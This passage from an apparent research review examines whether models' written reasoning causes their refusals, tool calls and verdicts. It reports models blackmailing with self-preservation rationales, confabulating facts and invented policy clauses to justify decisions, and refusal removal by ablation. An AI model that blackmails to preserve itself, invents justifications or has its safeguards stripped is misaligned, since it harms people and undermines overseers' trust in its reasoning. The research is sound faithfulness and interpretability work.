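Steering tests more directly whether an early signal matters. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) applied it to a different decision, whether a model should call an outside tool such as a search function or answer without one. They studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, When2Call and one they built from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

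The probes predicted the decision before the first token of reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.90 for every combination of model and benchmark and above 0.95 for three of the four. Some of these predictions were probably easy. The tool list in a When2Call prompt can be empty, which rules out a tool call from the start, and the BFCL prompts pair straightforward requests with ones that none of the available tools fit. As with refusals, the signal dipped early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. The predictions before the reasoning and at its end matched over 80 percent of the time, so something may have changed during the reasoning in up to a fifth of cases. The early agreement was lower for gpt-oss-20b, which the team tested separately.

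To steer the models, the team averaged the hidden states from before the reasoning over cases that led to a tool call, and did the same for cases that didn't. Call these averages $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. The difference between them gives a direction, which the team added to the hidden state *h*:

$$h' = h + \alpha(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

A positive α pushes the model toward calling a tool and a negative α pushes it away. In each condition, the team steered 100 examples in which the model had originally made the opposite choice. They put the share of decisions that flipped at 7 to 79 percent, depending on the model and benchmark. With the strongest steering, the percentages were as follows:

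| Model and benchmark | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

Adding a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions at all, so the effect wasn't due to general disruption.

When steering changed the decision, the reasoning usually changed too. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model writes in its reasoning that it has no way to play music, and it tells the user so. With steering, it identifies the same mismatch but infers that the user must want the volume tool, and it sets the volume to 100.

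Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models sort such changes into six categories. Among the When2Call cases where steering flipped Qwen3-4B's decision to calling a tool, the two models agreed on the category for 58. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B's reasoning supported the call with made-up facts, values or user intentions. In the other five, the reasoning mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds.

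When steering prevented a tool call, the most common result for Qwen3-4B on When2Call was instead long, repetitive hedging. Asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model expressed doubt about whether it also needed to name the state, then asked the user for more information. So the models often wrote justifications for decisions that steering had caused, but they didn't always make things up to do so.

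These results show that the direction affects the decision, but they don't show that the decision was complete before the reasoning began. The team computed the direction from hidden states before the reasoning, but added it throughout the prompt and at every token the model wrote. Steering also worked better when Qwen3-4B reasoned first. On When2Call, the strongest steering induced a tool call in 62 percent of cases with reasoning and 29 percent without it. That would be surprising if the reasoning were only commentary on a finished decision. The steered reasoning may have helped push the model toward the new answer, or steering may have had more effect simply because it was applied to more tokens.

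### False premises and conclusions that don't follow

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran similar experiments on five smaller chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, which write out reasoning when asked but have no special training for it. The models answered questions with two possible answers. They had to spot anachronisms, judge whether a social interaction is acceptable, decide whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and check whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

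The team probed the hidden state for the model's answer at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. The probes scored 0.99 or above on anachronisms and social judgments, 0.81 to 0.96 on sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Writing out the reasoning also helped most overall on logical deduction, where it raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, for example, from 65.4 to 89.6 percent. When a model has to work out the answer, its hidden state contains less information about that answer before the reasoning starts.

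Cox and colleagues then steered the models toward the wrong answer by pushing their hidden states along the probe's direction. As a control, they pushed the hidden states equally far in random directions. The random pushes flipped up to about half of the answers, which is what guessing would produce, but pushes along the probe's direction always flipped more. The gap was largest in the bigger models.

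When steering produced a wrong answer, the team had GPT-5-mini check whether the stated premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them. They call it confabulation when the conclusion follows but a premise is false. For example, one steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a sentence about Messi shooting a free throw seem plausible. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Many cases failed both checks, especially on logical deduction and under stronger steering.

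Rule citations could go wrong in the same two ways. A model might invent a clause that forbids the request, or quote a real clause that doesn't cover it and refuse anyway. The second would resemble non-entailment, in which the answer changes without support from the text. Cox and colleagues argue from such cases that a model's answer doesn't always depend on its written reasoning. But they steered every token the model wrote, including the answer, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the answer directly. A mismatch between a clause and a refusal is also weak evidence without an intervention, since a model that is using a rule to decide can still recall or apply it incorrectly.

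The team also tried the method on one reasoning model. The probe predicted its answers with some success, but steering rarely changed them. The results may therefore not hold for models like gpt-oss, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

### Reasoning that comes after the answer

A model may also settle on an answer partway through its reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for this point in gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B, using problems in mathematics, logic and science. They cut each chain of thought off after every sentence, forced the model to answer and recorded its confidence in the answer it gave. If $p_i$ is the confidence after sentence *i*, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest jump:

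$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

For example, if the confidence after five successive sentences is 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.90 and 0.92, the boundary is the fourth sentence, where confidence jumps from 0.15 to 0.90. Real cases often had a similarly clear jump. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to one set of mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the second largest.

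On average, the boundary fell nearer the middle of the reasoning than the end, but its position varied greatly by model. Gemma often reached it after 13 to 23 percent of the tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. The text after the boundary was often full of hedging and rechecking, but the answer hardly ever changed.

Scalena and colleagues left out every case in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning or in which reasoning added little confidence. Their results therefore can't show how often an answer is settled from the start. But in all the cases they kept, the model needed some of its reasoning to reach its final answer with confidence, so early commitment isn't universal.

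Other teams have found that models commit to a decision at different points. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, estimate that models write 52 to 88 percent of their reasoning tokens after the answer is recoverable. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), where models had to choose actions, a median of 50.6 percent of the reasoning came after the choice had settled. Words related to checking were nearly four times as common in that later part. In *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), which used problems with several valid solutions, gpt-oss-20b settled on one only about 80 percent of the way through its reasoning.

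Estimates of when a model commits to an answer vary partly because papers define commitment differently. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) counts a model as committed only if the eventual answer leads by a sufficient margin and never loses the lead again. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also uses a strict definition, under which a correct early answer doesn't count if the model would give a wrong one at any later point. In its arithmetic experiments, models could often produce the right answer straight from the prompt, became less able to do so partway through the reasoning, and committed stably only near the end. The paper concludes that the early information is "available to a diagnostic", which is a weaker claim than that the model has settled on the answer. Similarly, a probe that predicts a refusal does not necessarily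 show that the model has settled on refusing.

### Why a predictable decision can still depend on the text

A probe at the first token could predict a refusal very well even if the refusal depends on text the model has yet to write. The prompt could make it almost certain that the model will write a certain kind of reasoning, and that reasoning could then produce the refusal. Similarly, anyone who sees the first domino in a long row fall can predict that the last one will, but the last one wouldn't fall if one in between were removed.

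A model's answer can be predictable before it writes any reasoning and still change when the reasoning is altered. On Cox and colleagues' anachronism task, probes predicted the answers almost perfectly before any reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis usually left the answer unchanged, as it did on most of the other tasks. But when the team replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, each of the five models changed more than half of its answers.

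An experiment by Scalena and colleagues seems at first to support the view that late reasoning does nothing. They slightly changed some of the numbers in chains of thought that gpt-oss-20b had written for hard mathematics problems. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers after the commitment boundary, 95 percent of answers stayed the same, compared with 61 percent when they changed 20 percent of the numbers before it. When they changed half of the numbers, 72 percent of answers stayed the same for changes after the boundary and 27 percent for changes before it.

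The comparison isn't quite even, because when the team corrupted the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text from which to recover. When they corrupted the later numbers, they left the earlier part intact, and it was enough to give the answer by itself. The model still changed its answer in 28 percent of cases when half of the later numbers were wrong, so it was evidently using that part too. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that text after the boundary is useless. They measured only its effect on an answer they had forced the model to give, and forcing an answer may cut short deliberation that would otherwise have continued.

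The June experiment avoids this last problem for refusals by letting the model continue naturally. It is good evidence that ordinary reasoning seldom overturns a likely refusal. It doesn't show what would happen if the reasoning contained something the model would rarely write unprompted, such as a clause that clearly permits the request.

### Where an early decision comes from

If a model's refusal is fixed before it starts to reason, and nothing it writes later would change that, then citing a clause in its reasoning didn't cause the refusal. A rule learned in training still could have, and so could an alarming word in the request. A probe could predict the refusal equally well in either case. Early prediction is therefore evidence against the citation causing the decision, but it can't show whether a learned rule caused it or the cited rule is a post-hoc rationalization.

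Some evidence suggests that early signals contain more than a yes or no. When Cox and colleagues translated their probe directions into the words that the model associates with them, the words tended to be general concepts that bear on the answer, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, rather than labels for the answer choices. A refusal probe might likewise be detecting a concept such as "dangerous" or "not allowed". The difference matters because a model could classify a request as dangerous without referring to a policy, while what is allowed depends on the rules.

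Training also affects how well a probe can predict the decision at the first token. In the June experiment, training the models on safety reasoning from outside sources, including the STAR-1 data, lowered the first-token AUROC by 0.11 on average. The trained models' decisions may depend more on their reasoning, or information about the decision may still be present at the first token in a form the probe reads less easily.

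None of these experiments changed a rule while keeping the request the same. A researcher could put a policy in the prompt, change only the rule, and read the hidden state before the reasoning begins. If the hidden state no longer predicted a refusal once the policy allowed the request, the early decision would depend on the rule. If it still predicted a refusal, the prediction would reflect something else about the request, and the model would have to reverse the early decision during its reasoning to follow the new policy.

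## Does changing the written reasoning change the decision?

One way to test whether a decision depends on written reasoning is to change the reasoning and see whether the decision changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) either cut a model's reasoning short and made the model answer early, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the answer stayed the same, it probably hadn't depended much on the removed or corrupted text. Models relied heavily on their reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others.

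Later experiments show fairly clearly that when a model could either refuse or comply with a request, the text of its reasoning often determines which it does. Nobody seems to have shown that the particular sentence citing a rule has this effect.

### What an edit can get wrong

Cutting reasoning short changes its format as well as its content. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to intervene or hold back. Without any reasoning, the base model intervened almost every time. Truncating the reasoning changed many decisions, but disrupting the format alone was enough to push the model toward intervening. The paper therefore compared truncated reasoning with neutral filler text. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back toward those the model made with the full reasoning, so the content did matter, but less than truncation alone suggested.

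Replacing a step with a different one can also make the step seem more important than it is. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had Qwen3-4B follow chains of facts about made-up words and write down the result of each step. They arranged the facts so that changing one step to a different word should lead to a known new answer. The model gave that answer in 88.2 percent of cases when they edited the text, and in 76.9 percent when they left the text alone and replaced the hidden states at that step. They suggest that after a text edit, the model may simply be rereading a transcript that is no longer consistent.

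The limits of the second method may explain some of that gap. Replacing the hidden states at the original fact in the prompt should change the answer every time, but it did so in only 83 percent of cases. Under both methods, most of the written steps mattered in this task, where the model had little chance of reaching the answer without them.

### Using text the model could have written

An edit can also have too little effect, because a sentence written by an experimenter may fit badly with the text before it, and the model may ignore or correct it. Resampling avoids this problem if the experimenter keeps only the continuations whose next sentence has the desired meaning, because the new sentence is then one the model might well have written anyway.

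In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or expose private information. They added sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, which were either handwritten or taken from different models or from the same model in other contexts. All of these changed the outcome very little on average. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail. In the blackmail scenario, 11.4 percent of the resampled sentences had no visible effect on the text right after them, compared with about a quarter of the others.

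The comparison doesn't isolate doubt or ethical concern perfectly, because a sentence the model writes for a particular context may contain more than the experimenter was looking for, such as a hint of a different plan. But it does show why a failed edit is weak evidence. If someone pastes a permissive clause into a model's reasoning and the model still refuses, the model may have ignored the clause only because it looked out of place.

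Pasted text can still control a decision when there is enough of it. Researchers trying to control models, rather than explain them, compared several kinds of edit in five settings. Inserting the same steering text at random points throughout the reasoning generally worked best, while resampling did little. But their resampling only avoided certain phrases, so the model could express the same plan in other words. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned its way back to refusing after the first edit and complied only after the second. These results don't show that the model's own text normally controls its decisions.

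Models also tend to repeat ideas that an experimenter has removed. Macar and colleagues call the number of resamplings needed to keep an idea from returning its resilience. To measure how much an idea matters, they use only continuations in which it never comes back. Let *Q* be the distribution of outcomes with the original sentence in place and *P* the distribution without the idea. The importance of the sentence is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

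$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

It is zero when removing the idea makes no difference. The outcomes *a* were six categories of response, from explicit blackmail to accepting the situation.

Macar and colleagues applied this to sentences in which models gave self-preservation as a reason for blackmail, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." They took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. The self-preservation sentences usually disappeared for good after one to four resamplings, and their importance, measured as a divergence, was about 0.001 to 0.003. For an evenly split yes-or-no decision, a divergence of 0.002 corresponds to a shift from 50 to about 53 percent. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects.

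This is the closest parallel to deleting a rule citation, because in both cases the model states a reason for what it does. Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation statements work more like post-hoc rationalizations than causes. But their test covers only the statements. A tendency toward self-preservation could still have shaped the plan without the model mentioning it, just as a policy can cause a refusal even if the sentence citing it has no effect.

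### Several chains of thought for one prompt

Yamaguchi and colleagues studied refusals in four open models by comparing unedited chains of thought that a model wrote for the same prompt. Their main set contained 1,946 prompts from five safety benchmarks, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For this comparison they added 500 borderline prompts, because some models, especially gpt-oss-20b, refused so many prompts in the main set. For each prompt, a model wrote five chains of thought, and for each chain it wrote five answers, giving up to 25 answers per prompt. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance, without seeing the reasoning.

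The comparison uses the standard deviation σ, which measures how spread out a set of scores is. Let $s_i$ be all the scores for prompt *i*, and $s_{ij}$ the scores for the answers that followed its chain of thought *j*. One measure averages the spread of $s_i$ over all the prompts. The other averages the spread of $s_{ij}$ over the chains for each prompt, and then over the prompts:

$$S_{\text{prompt}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,\sigma(s_i), \qquad S_{\text{chain}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\Big(\operatorname*{mean}_{j}\,\sigma(s_{ij})\Big).$$

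Suppose a prompt has two chains of thought. Every answer after the first chain scores 0, and every answer after the second scores 1. The scores across both chains average 0.5, and each lies 0.5 from that average, so the spread for the prompt is 0.5. Within each chain the scores are identical, so the spread is 0. Someone who knew the chain of thought could therefore predict the score perfectly, which they couldn't do from the prompt alone.

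If the model had settled on an outcome before reasoning, or if the reasoning made no difference, fixing the chain of thought would not reduce the spread. Yamaguchi and colleagues found a reduction in every model:

| Model | Average compliance score | Spread with the prompt fixed | Spread with the prompt and reasoning fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
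| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The averages overstate the reduction somewhat, because five answers tend to show less spread than 25 even when they come from the same distribution. If the reasoning had no effect and a model complied with a prompt 10 percent of the time, the expected spread would be about 0.28 across 25 answers and 0.17 across five. This difference could explain much of the drop in Qwen3-8B, but not the drop of over 90 percent in gpt-oss-20b.

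Stronger evidence comes from individual prompts that behaved like the two-chain example. One was a request for a social media post arguing for a ban on surrogacy. gpt-oss-20b wrote five chains of thought, and Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled ten answers from each. The chains' average scores were 1.00, 0.95, 0, 0 and 0. Since the prompt was the same every time, only the text of the reasoning could have caused the differences in average score.

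However, a complete chain of thought usually contains its own conclusion. If it ends with "Must refuse", the model will almost certainly refuse, and holding the whole chain fixed cannot show which earlier sentence led to that conclusion. To find out, Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled from successive points in the reasoning, generating ten continuations from each. They did this for two of the models, using 32 prompts per model on which different chains led to different outcomes.

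In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome often became nearly certain after a single sentence of reasoning, and tiny differences in that sentence could change it. For one prompt, an opening that began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" led to compliance, with an average score of 0.98 across 15 continuations. An opening that began "someone is asking me how to" and described almost the same request always led to refusal. The same two openings gave scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in the Qwen-based model, which was also trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Neither opening mentions a rule. The wording may matter because it presents the request as either the model's own question or someone else's, but that distinction didn't predict the outcome for every prompt.

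gpt-oss-20b settled on an outcome more gradually over the course of its reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may have taught the smaller model the form of deliberation without its full function. gpt-oss-20b learned to reason through reinforcement learning and had training in deliberative alignment, so it might make more use of what it writes. It is also a larger model, and with only two models in the comparison, it isn't possible to say which difference mattered.

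### Reasoning can hold a refusal in place

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) combined steering with changes to the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. Steering reversed the refusal in 39 percent of cases when the original reasoning stayed in place, 70 percent when there was no reasoning, and 94 percent when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. That new reasoning still reversed 48 percent of refusals when the answer itself was not steered.

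The original reasoning therefore seems to have helped keep the model refusing, while the new reasoning helped it comply. Part of the difference between 39 and 70 percent may be due to the change in format, since *Why2Speak* found that the format change from removing reasoning can alter decisions by itself. The 48 percent figure doesn't have this problem, because the model still had a full chain of thought, and it shows that the text had an effect of its own. But the drop from 94 to 48 percent shows that something besides the text also kept the model refusing.

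In the examples that Yang and colleagues inspected, the steered reasoning also left out the ethical reasons for refusing that the original reasoning emphasized. They did not check whether this held for every request, or whether removing only the ethical reasons would have made the model comply.

Yamaguchi and colleagues saw something similar with a policy citation. The model gpt-oss-20b had refused a request, citing an "Illicit behavior" policy. The researchers removed a direction associated with refusal from its hidden states and gave it the same request again. This time it complied, and in the printed part of its new reasoning it speculated about legitimate purposes and cited no policy. The citation may have been supporting the refusal, or both may have depended on the same internal state.

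Reasoning can also change how a model treats a rule. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on scenarios in which following a stated rule would harm someone, and compared the option it chose without reasoning to the action it took after reasoning. Across 258 usable scenarios, the model kept its choice in 124 and moved to or from a neutral option in 90. In the other 44, it switched between following the rule and departing from it, and 42 of those switches were toward following it.

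Without reasoning, the model chose to follow the rule in only 27 scenarios, so few decisions could change away from it, which makes the 42-to-2 split less striking. The choice without reasoning also came from a forced selection repeated over eight orderings of the options, while the choice after reasoning was a single sample, so some of the changes may be due to chance or to the format.

### Do answers follow altered reasoning?

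If a model's answer depends on its reasoning, altering the reasoning should alter the answer in a predictable way. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested this on 12 open reasoning models with 7,186 items, from mathematics and code to legal questions. For each item, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. Han and colleagues put this argument at the start of the model's chain of thought, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They analyzed only cases where the argument opposed the position the model had taken on its own.

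Let *o* be the model's normal output and *o′* its output after the inserted argument. Han and colleagues count the model as faithful on an item if

$$\chi(o) = 1, \quad \chi(o') = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \kappa(o, o') = 1.$$

Here χ is 1 if the output keeps the same position from reasoning to answer, or justifies any change by identifying a specific problem in the earlier text. κ is 1 if the insertion changes the position in the model's reasoning or answer.

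By this standard, 49.7 percent of the outputs were unfaithful. Most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion. For example, a model might receive an argument that a contract is void, then call the contract valid without saying what was wrong with the argument. An output also counts as unfaithful if the model openly identifies the mistake and returns to its original answer, because κ is then 0. The figure is therefore not the share of answers on which reasoning had no effect.

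gpt-oss-20b was faithful on only 32.1 percent of items, and the larger gpt-oss-120b on 27.5 percent. This seems to contradict the results from Yamaguchi and colleagues, in which the answers of gpt-oss-20b nearly always followed its reasoning. But they fixed complete chains that the model had written itself, while Han and colleagues inserted a flawed argument from another model and let gpt-oss reason further. The gpt-oss models often abandoned the argument immediately. They may be good at noticing text that doesn't belong. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* reports a direction in the hidden states of gpt-oss-120b that encodes how well the reasoning fits the prompt, which could help with this.

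Legal questions had the highest average score, at 70.2 percent, compared with 28.1 percent for mathematics and 24.2 percent for code. Han and colleagues suggest that legal questions allow several defensible lines of argument, so a model can follow an inserted one without contradicting itself. In mathematics, it has to repair an error to finish the problem, and it often does so without mentioning it. Applying a content policy to a borderline request is probably more like answering the legal questions, though these were multiple choice and involved no refusals.

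Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to applying a rule in *Breaking the Chain*. Twelve models filled in a structure, such as a checklist or rubric, and then gave a decision. Each task had a fixed procedure for deriving the decision from the structure, so the team knew how the decision should change when they edited an entry. In a chemistry grading task, for instance, the model marked each rubric item true or false, and the items' weights determined the grade. If the team changed a two-point item from true to false, the grade should have fallen by two points.

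The researchers compared how often a decision matched the structure the model had written, such as a checklist, with how often it matched both before and after they edited that structure. On three of the four tasks, the second figure was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower. In fact-checking, the figures were about 72 and 49 percent. Agreement between a checklist and a verdict is therefore not enough to show that the verdict came from the checklist.

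A model can fail to follow an edit because it ignores the edit or because it makes a mistake in working out the new result. When Somov and colleagues gave the models an external tool for that calculation, most of the problem disappeared. Stronger instructions helped only a little, while training the models to follow edited structures helped substantially. The models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one.

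The models relied less on the structure when they could do the task without it. They could answer 82 percent of the fact-checking questions correctly with no checklist, and many of their verdicts didn't change when the checklist did. Grading was much harder for them without a rubric, and on that task the strongest models had gaps of only about 6 to 13 points. Rule citations might follow the same pattern. A model can probably recognize a clearly harmful request without consulting any clause, but it might need to work through the conditions of a detailed policy to judge a borderline one. However, the experiments didn't test long chains of thought, and the team had switched off the Qwen3 models' built-in reasoning mode.

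### Differences between prompts and within one prompt

The finding that reasoning affects refusals is largely compatible with the finding that refusals are predictable before reasoning begins, because the two concern different kinds of variation. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) reports the June 2026 experiment that predicted refusals from the first token, and describes reasoning about safety as closer to completing a prefix than to deliberating.

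Let *Y* be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. Let $q_x$ be the probability of refusal given the prompt *x*, and $q_{x,z}$ the probability given both the prompt and a chain of thought *z*. The total variance in refusals then has three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(q_x)}_{\text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(q_{x,z} \mid x)\big]}_{\text{between chains for one prompt}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[q_{x,z}(1-q_{x,z})\big]}_{\text{between answers to one chain}}.$$

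A probe at the start of the reasoning mainly picks up differences between prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how much of the remaining variation depends on the chain of thought. Even when there is a great deal of variation between prompts, some variation can still depend on the chain of thought.

Their figures for gpt-oss-20b allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation in compliance was between prompts. The average compliance score was 0.228. If nearly all scores were 0 or 1, the total variance would be 0.228 × 0.772, or about 0.176. The average standard deviation for a single prompt was 0.045, and no standard deviation on this scale can exceed 0.5. The average variance within a prompt is therefore at most 0.5 × 0.045, or 0.0225, which is 13 percent of the total. At least 87 percent of the variation was therefore between prompts. On such a set, a probe could predict most outcomes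 from the prompt alone, but the chain of thought might still determine the outcome in the cases the probe could not predict. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the same calculation allows up to 45 percent of the variation to lie within prompts.

Ri and colleagues found that outcomes rarely changed after the first 20 percent of the reasoning, but they had held that first part fixed. If the opening sentence determines the outcome, as it often did in the distilled model, outcomes will vary little after that point even though the text determined the decision. The gradual pattern in gpt-oss-20b came from prompts chosen because different chains of reasoning led to different outcomes, whereas Ri and colleagues averaged over many prompts on which the outcome was never in doubt.

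Some of the disagreement is about what counts as deliberation. If a model's decision depends on whether its reasoning begins with "I'm trying to figure out" or "someone is asking me", the reasoning affects the decision, but the model isn't weighing reasons in any useful sense. One random word choice can change the decision, and the rest of the text builds on that choice. The model could then quote a policy clause that fits whichever decision it was already likely to make.

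### The sentence that cites the rule

A chain of thought can determine a decision even if the rule citation in it has no effect. In the gpt-oss-20b example, the policy citation came between two statements of the verdict. Holding the whole chain fixed keeps all three in place, so any of them could be responsible for the answer. The cause could also be an earlier sentence that describes the request without judging it.

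The influence on a decision may be spread across the reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint favoring a wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of thought that never mentioned it. They then added parts of that chain to a prompt without the hint. The more of the chain they added, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The model also wrote "Wait" 30 percent less often when the prompt included a hint. An alarming phrase in a request could affect reasoning in the same way, and the policy clause the model cites might be only the most noticeable result.

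No published study appears to have deleted or changed only the sentence that cites a rule and then measured the effect on the decision. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) replaces legal precedents in the text the model receives, and the model then writes its own reasoning about them. Researchers have edited other specific kinds of sentence in the reasoning. In a study of training against scheming (the covert pursuit of unapproved goals), they edited remarks about being tested.

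The methods for such an experiment already exist. In another part of their work, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants. They grouped similar sentences from many chains of thought and estimated the average effect of each group *C* on the chance of a yes:

$$\text{Effect}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{s_i \in C}\big[p(\text{yes} \mid s_1, \dots, s_i) - p(\text{yes} \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})\big].$$

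Sentences calling the applicant overqualified strongly pushed the decision toward rejection, so some stated reasons do affect the decision. An experimenter could measure the effect of rule citations, as a group, on refusals by using borderline requests that the model refuses in some runs and answers in others.

The formula can give a misleadingly small effect if the model almost always cites a rule at that point. Suppose that, just before the citation, 90 percent of continuations go on to cite a clause and always refuse, while the other 10 percent cite nothing and refuse half the time. The chance of refusal is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 before the citation and 1 after it. The formula gives an effect of only 0.05, although the refusal rate is 0.50 higher in continuations with a citation than in those without one.

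That larger difference could also be misleading. If a model cites a clause only after it has become more likely to refuse, the continuations without a citation will include more of the runs in which it was already more likely to comply, so they would contain fewer refusals even if the citation had no effect. A fairer comparison would replace "According to policy" and the clause with a resampled sentence that gives the same verdict but mentions no rule, such as "This request isn't allowed." The experimenter would also have to keep the model from citing a rule later.

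Policy clauses that a model has invented would make especially good test cases. The forum post *When a reasoning model uses CoT as a tool* describes gpt-oss refusing a request by citing policy violations it had made up. If removing a made-up clause from the reasoning led to fewer refusals, the written clause must have contributed to the refusals, because the model could not have learned a rule that doesn't exist.

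## Does the verdict change when the cited rule is swapped for another?

A swap test changes the rule in the prompt, rather than the model's reasoning, and keeps the facts fixed. Several teams ran such tests in 2026. In most of them the rule had some effect on the verdict, but models often kept a verdict that the new rule didn't support, even when they had named that rule correctly.

### Swapping one legal authority for another

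In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth tested legal citations directly. They used seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, including a reconstruction of Legal-Δ-14B, a model for legal reasoning. The prompt told each model to reason step by step, name the test, statute, precedent or clause it relied on, and end with a verdict. The questions came from four datasets:

- *ECHR* contains the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model decides whether there was a violation of a particular article of the European Convention on Human Rights.
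- *SCOTUS* contains opinions of the US Supreme Court. The model decides whether an opinion is mainly about a particular area of law.
- *ContractNLI* contains non-disclosure agreements. The model decides whether an agreement includes a particular obligation.
- *CaseHOLD* contains excerpts from US court decisions with the holding (the legal conclusion) removed. The model picks the missing holding from five options.

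For the first three datasets, each model answered two questions about the same facts, one naming the original authority and one naming an unrelated one. Each comparison usually had 30 cases, 15 where the answer to the original question was yes and 15 where it was no. For CaseHOLD, the team instead changed only the name of a precedent in the excerpt, replacing it with "Doe v. Roe".

The team illustrates the method with an invented case in which prison staff read a detainee's private medical correspondence without consent. The first question is whether this violates Article 8, which protects private and family life. The second is whether it violates Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment and which the facts don't obviously involve. A typical model names the article in its first sentence each time, and its verdict changes with the article, from a violation of Article 8 to no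 violation of Article 3.

The models named the authority in the question in 66.7 to 100 percent of their responses. Their verdicts changed less consistently. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the swap changed the verdict:

| Model | ECHR | SCOTUS | ContractNLI | CaseHOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.0 | 30.0 | 48.3 | 5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6 | 53.6 | 48.0 | 16.7 |
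| Llama-3-8B | 40.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7 | 60.0 | 43.3 | 8.3 |
| Legal-Δ-14B | 33.3 | 70.0 | 43.3 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.0 | 76.7 | not tested | not tested |

The largest model and the one for legal reasoning changed their verdicts most often on SCOTUS, but neither stood out on ECHR.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the naming rates, because even a model that applied every authority perfectly would keep many of its verdicts after the swap. For example, if the facts of a case violate neither Article 8 nor Article 3, "no violation" is the right answer to both questions.

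### Cases in which the verdict has to change

A model that follows the authority should change its verdict only when the two questions have different correct answers. In ContractNLI, the correct answers differed for 12 of the 30 agreements, so a flawless model would have changed its verdict in 40 percent of cases. Every model changed its verdict more often than that. Qwen3-8B changed 8 of the 12 verdicts that should have changed and 5 of the 18 that should have stayed the same, for a total of 13.

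On those 12 agreements, the models changed between 50.0 and 66.7 percent of the verdicts they gave. The team also ran five of the models on new samples of 30 cases from ECHR and SCOTUS, in which swapping the rule should always change the verdict. It changed in 21.4 to 53.3 percent of the ECHR cases and 33.3 to 66.7 percent of the SCOTUS cases.

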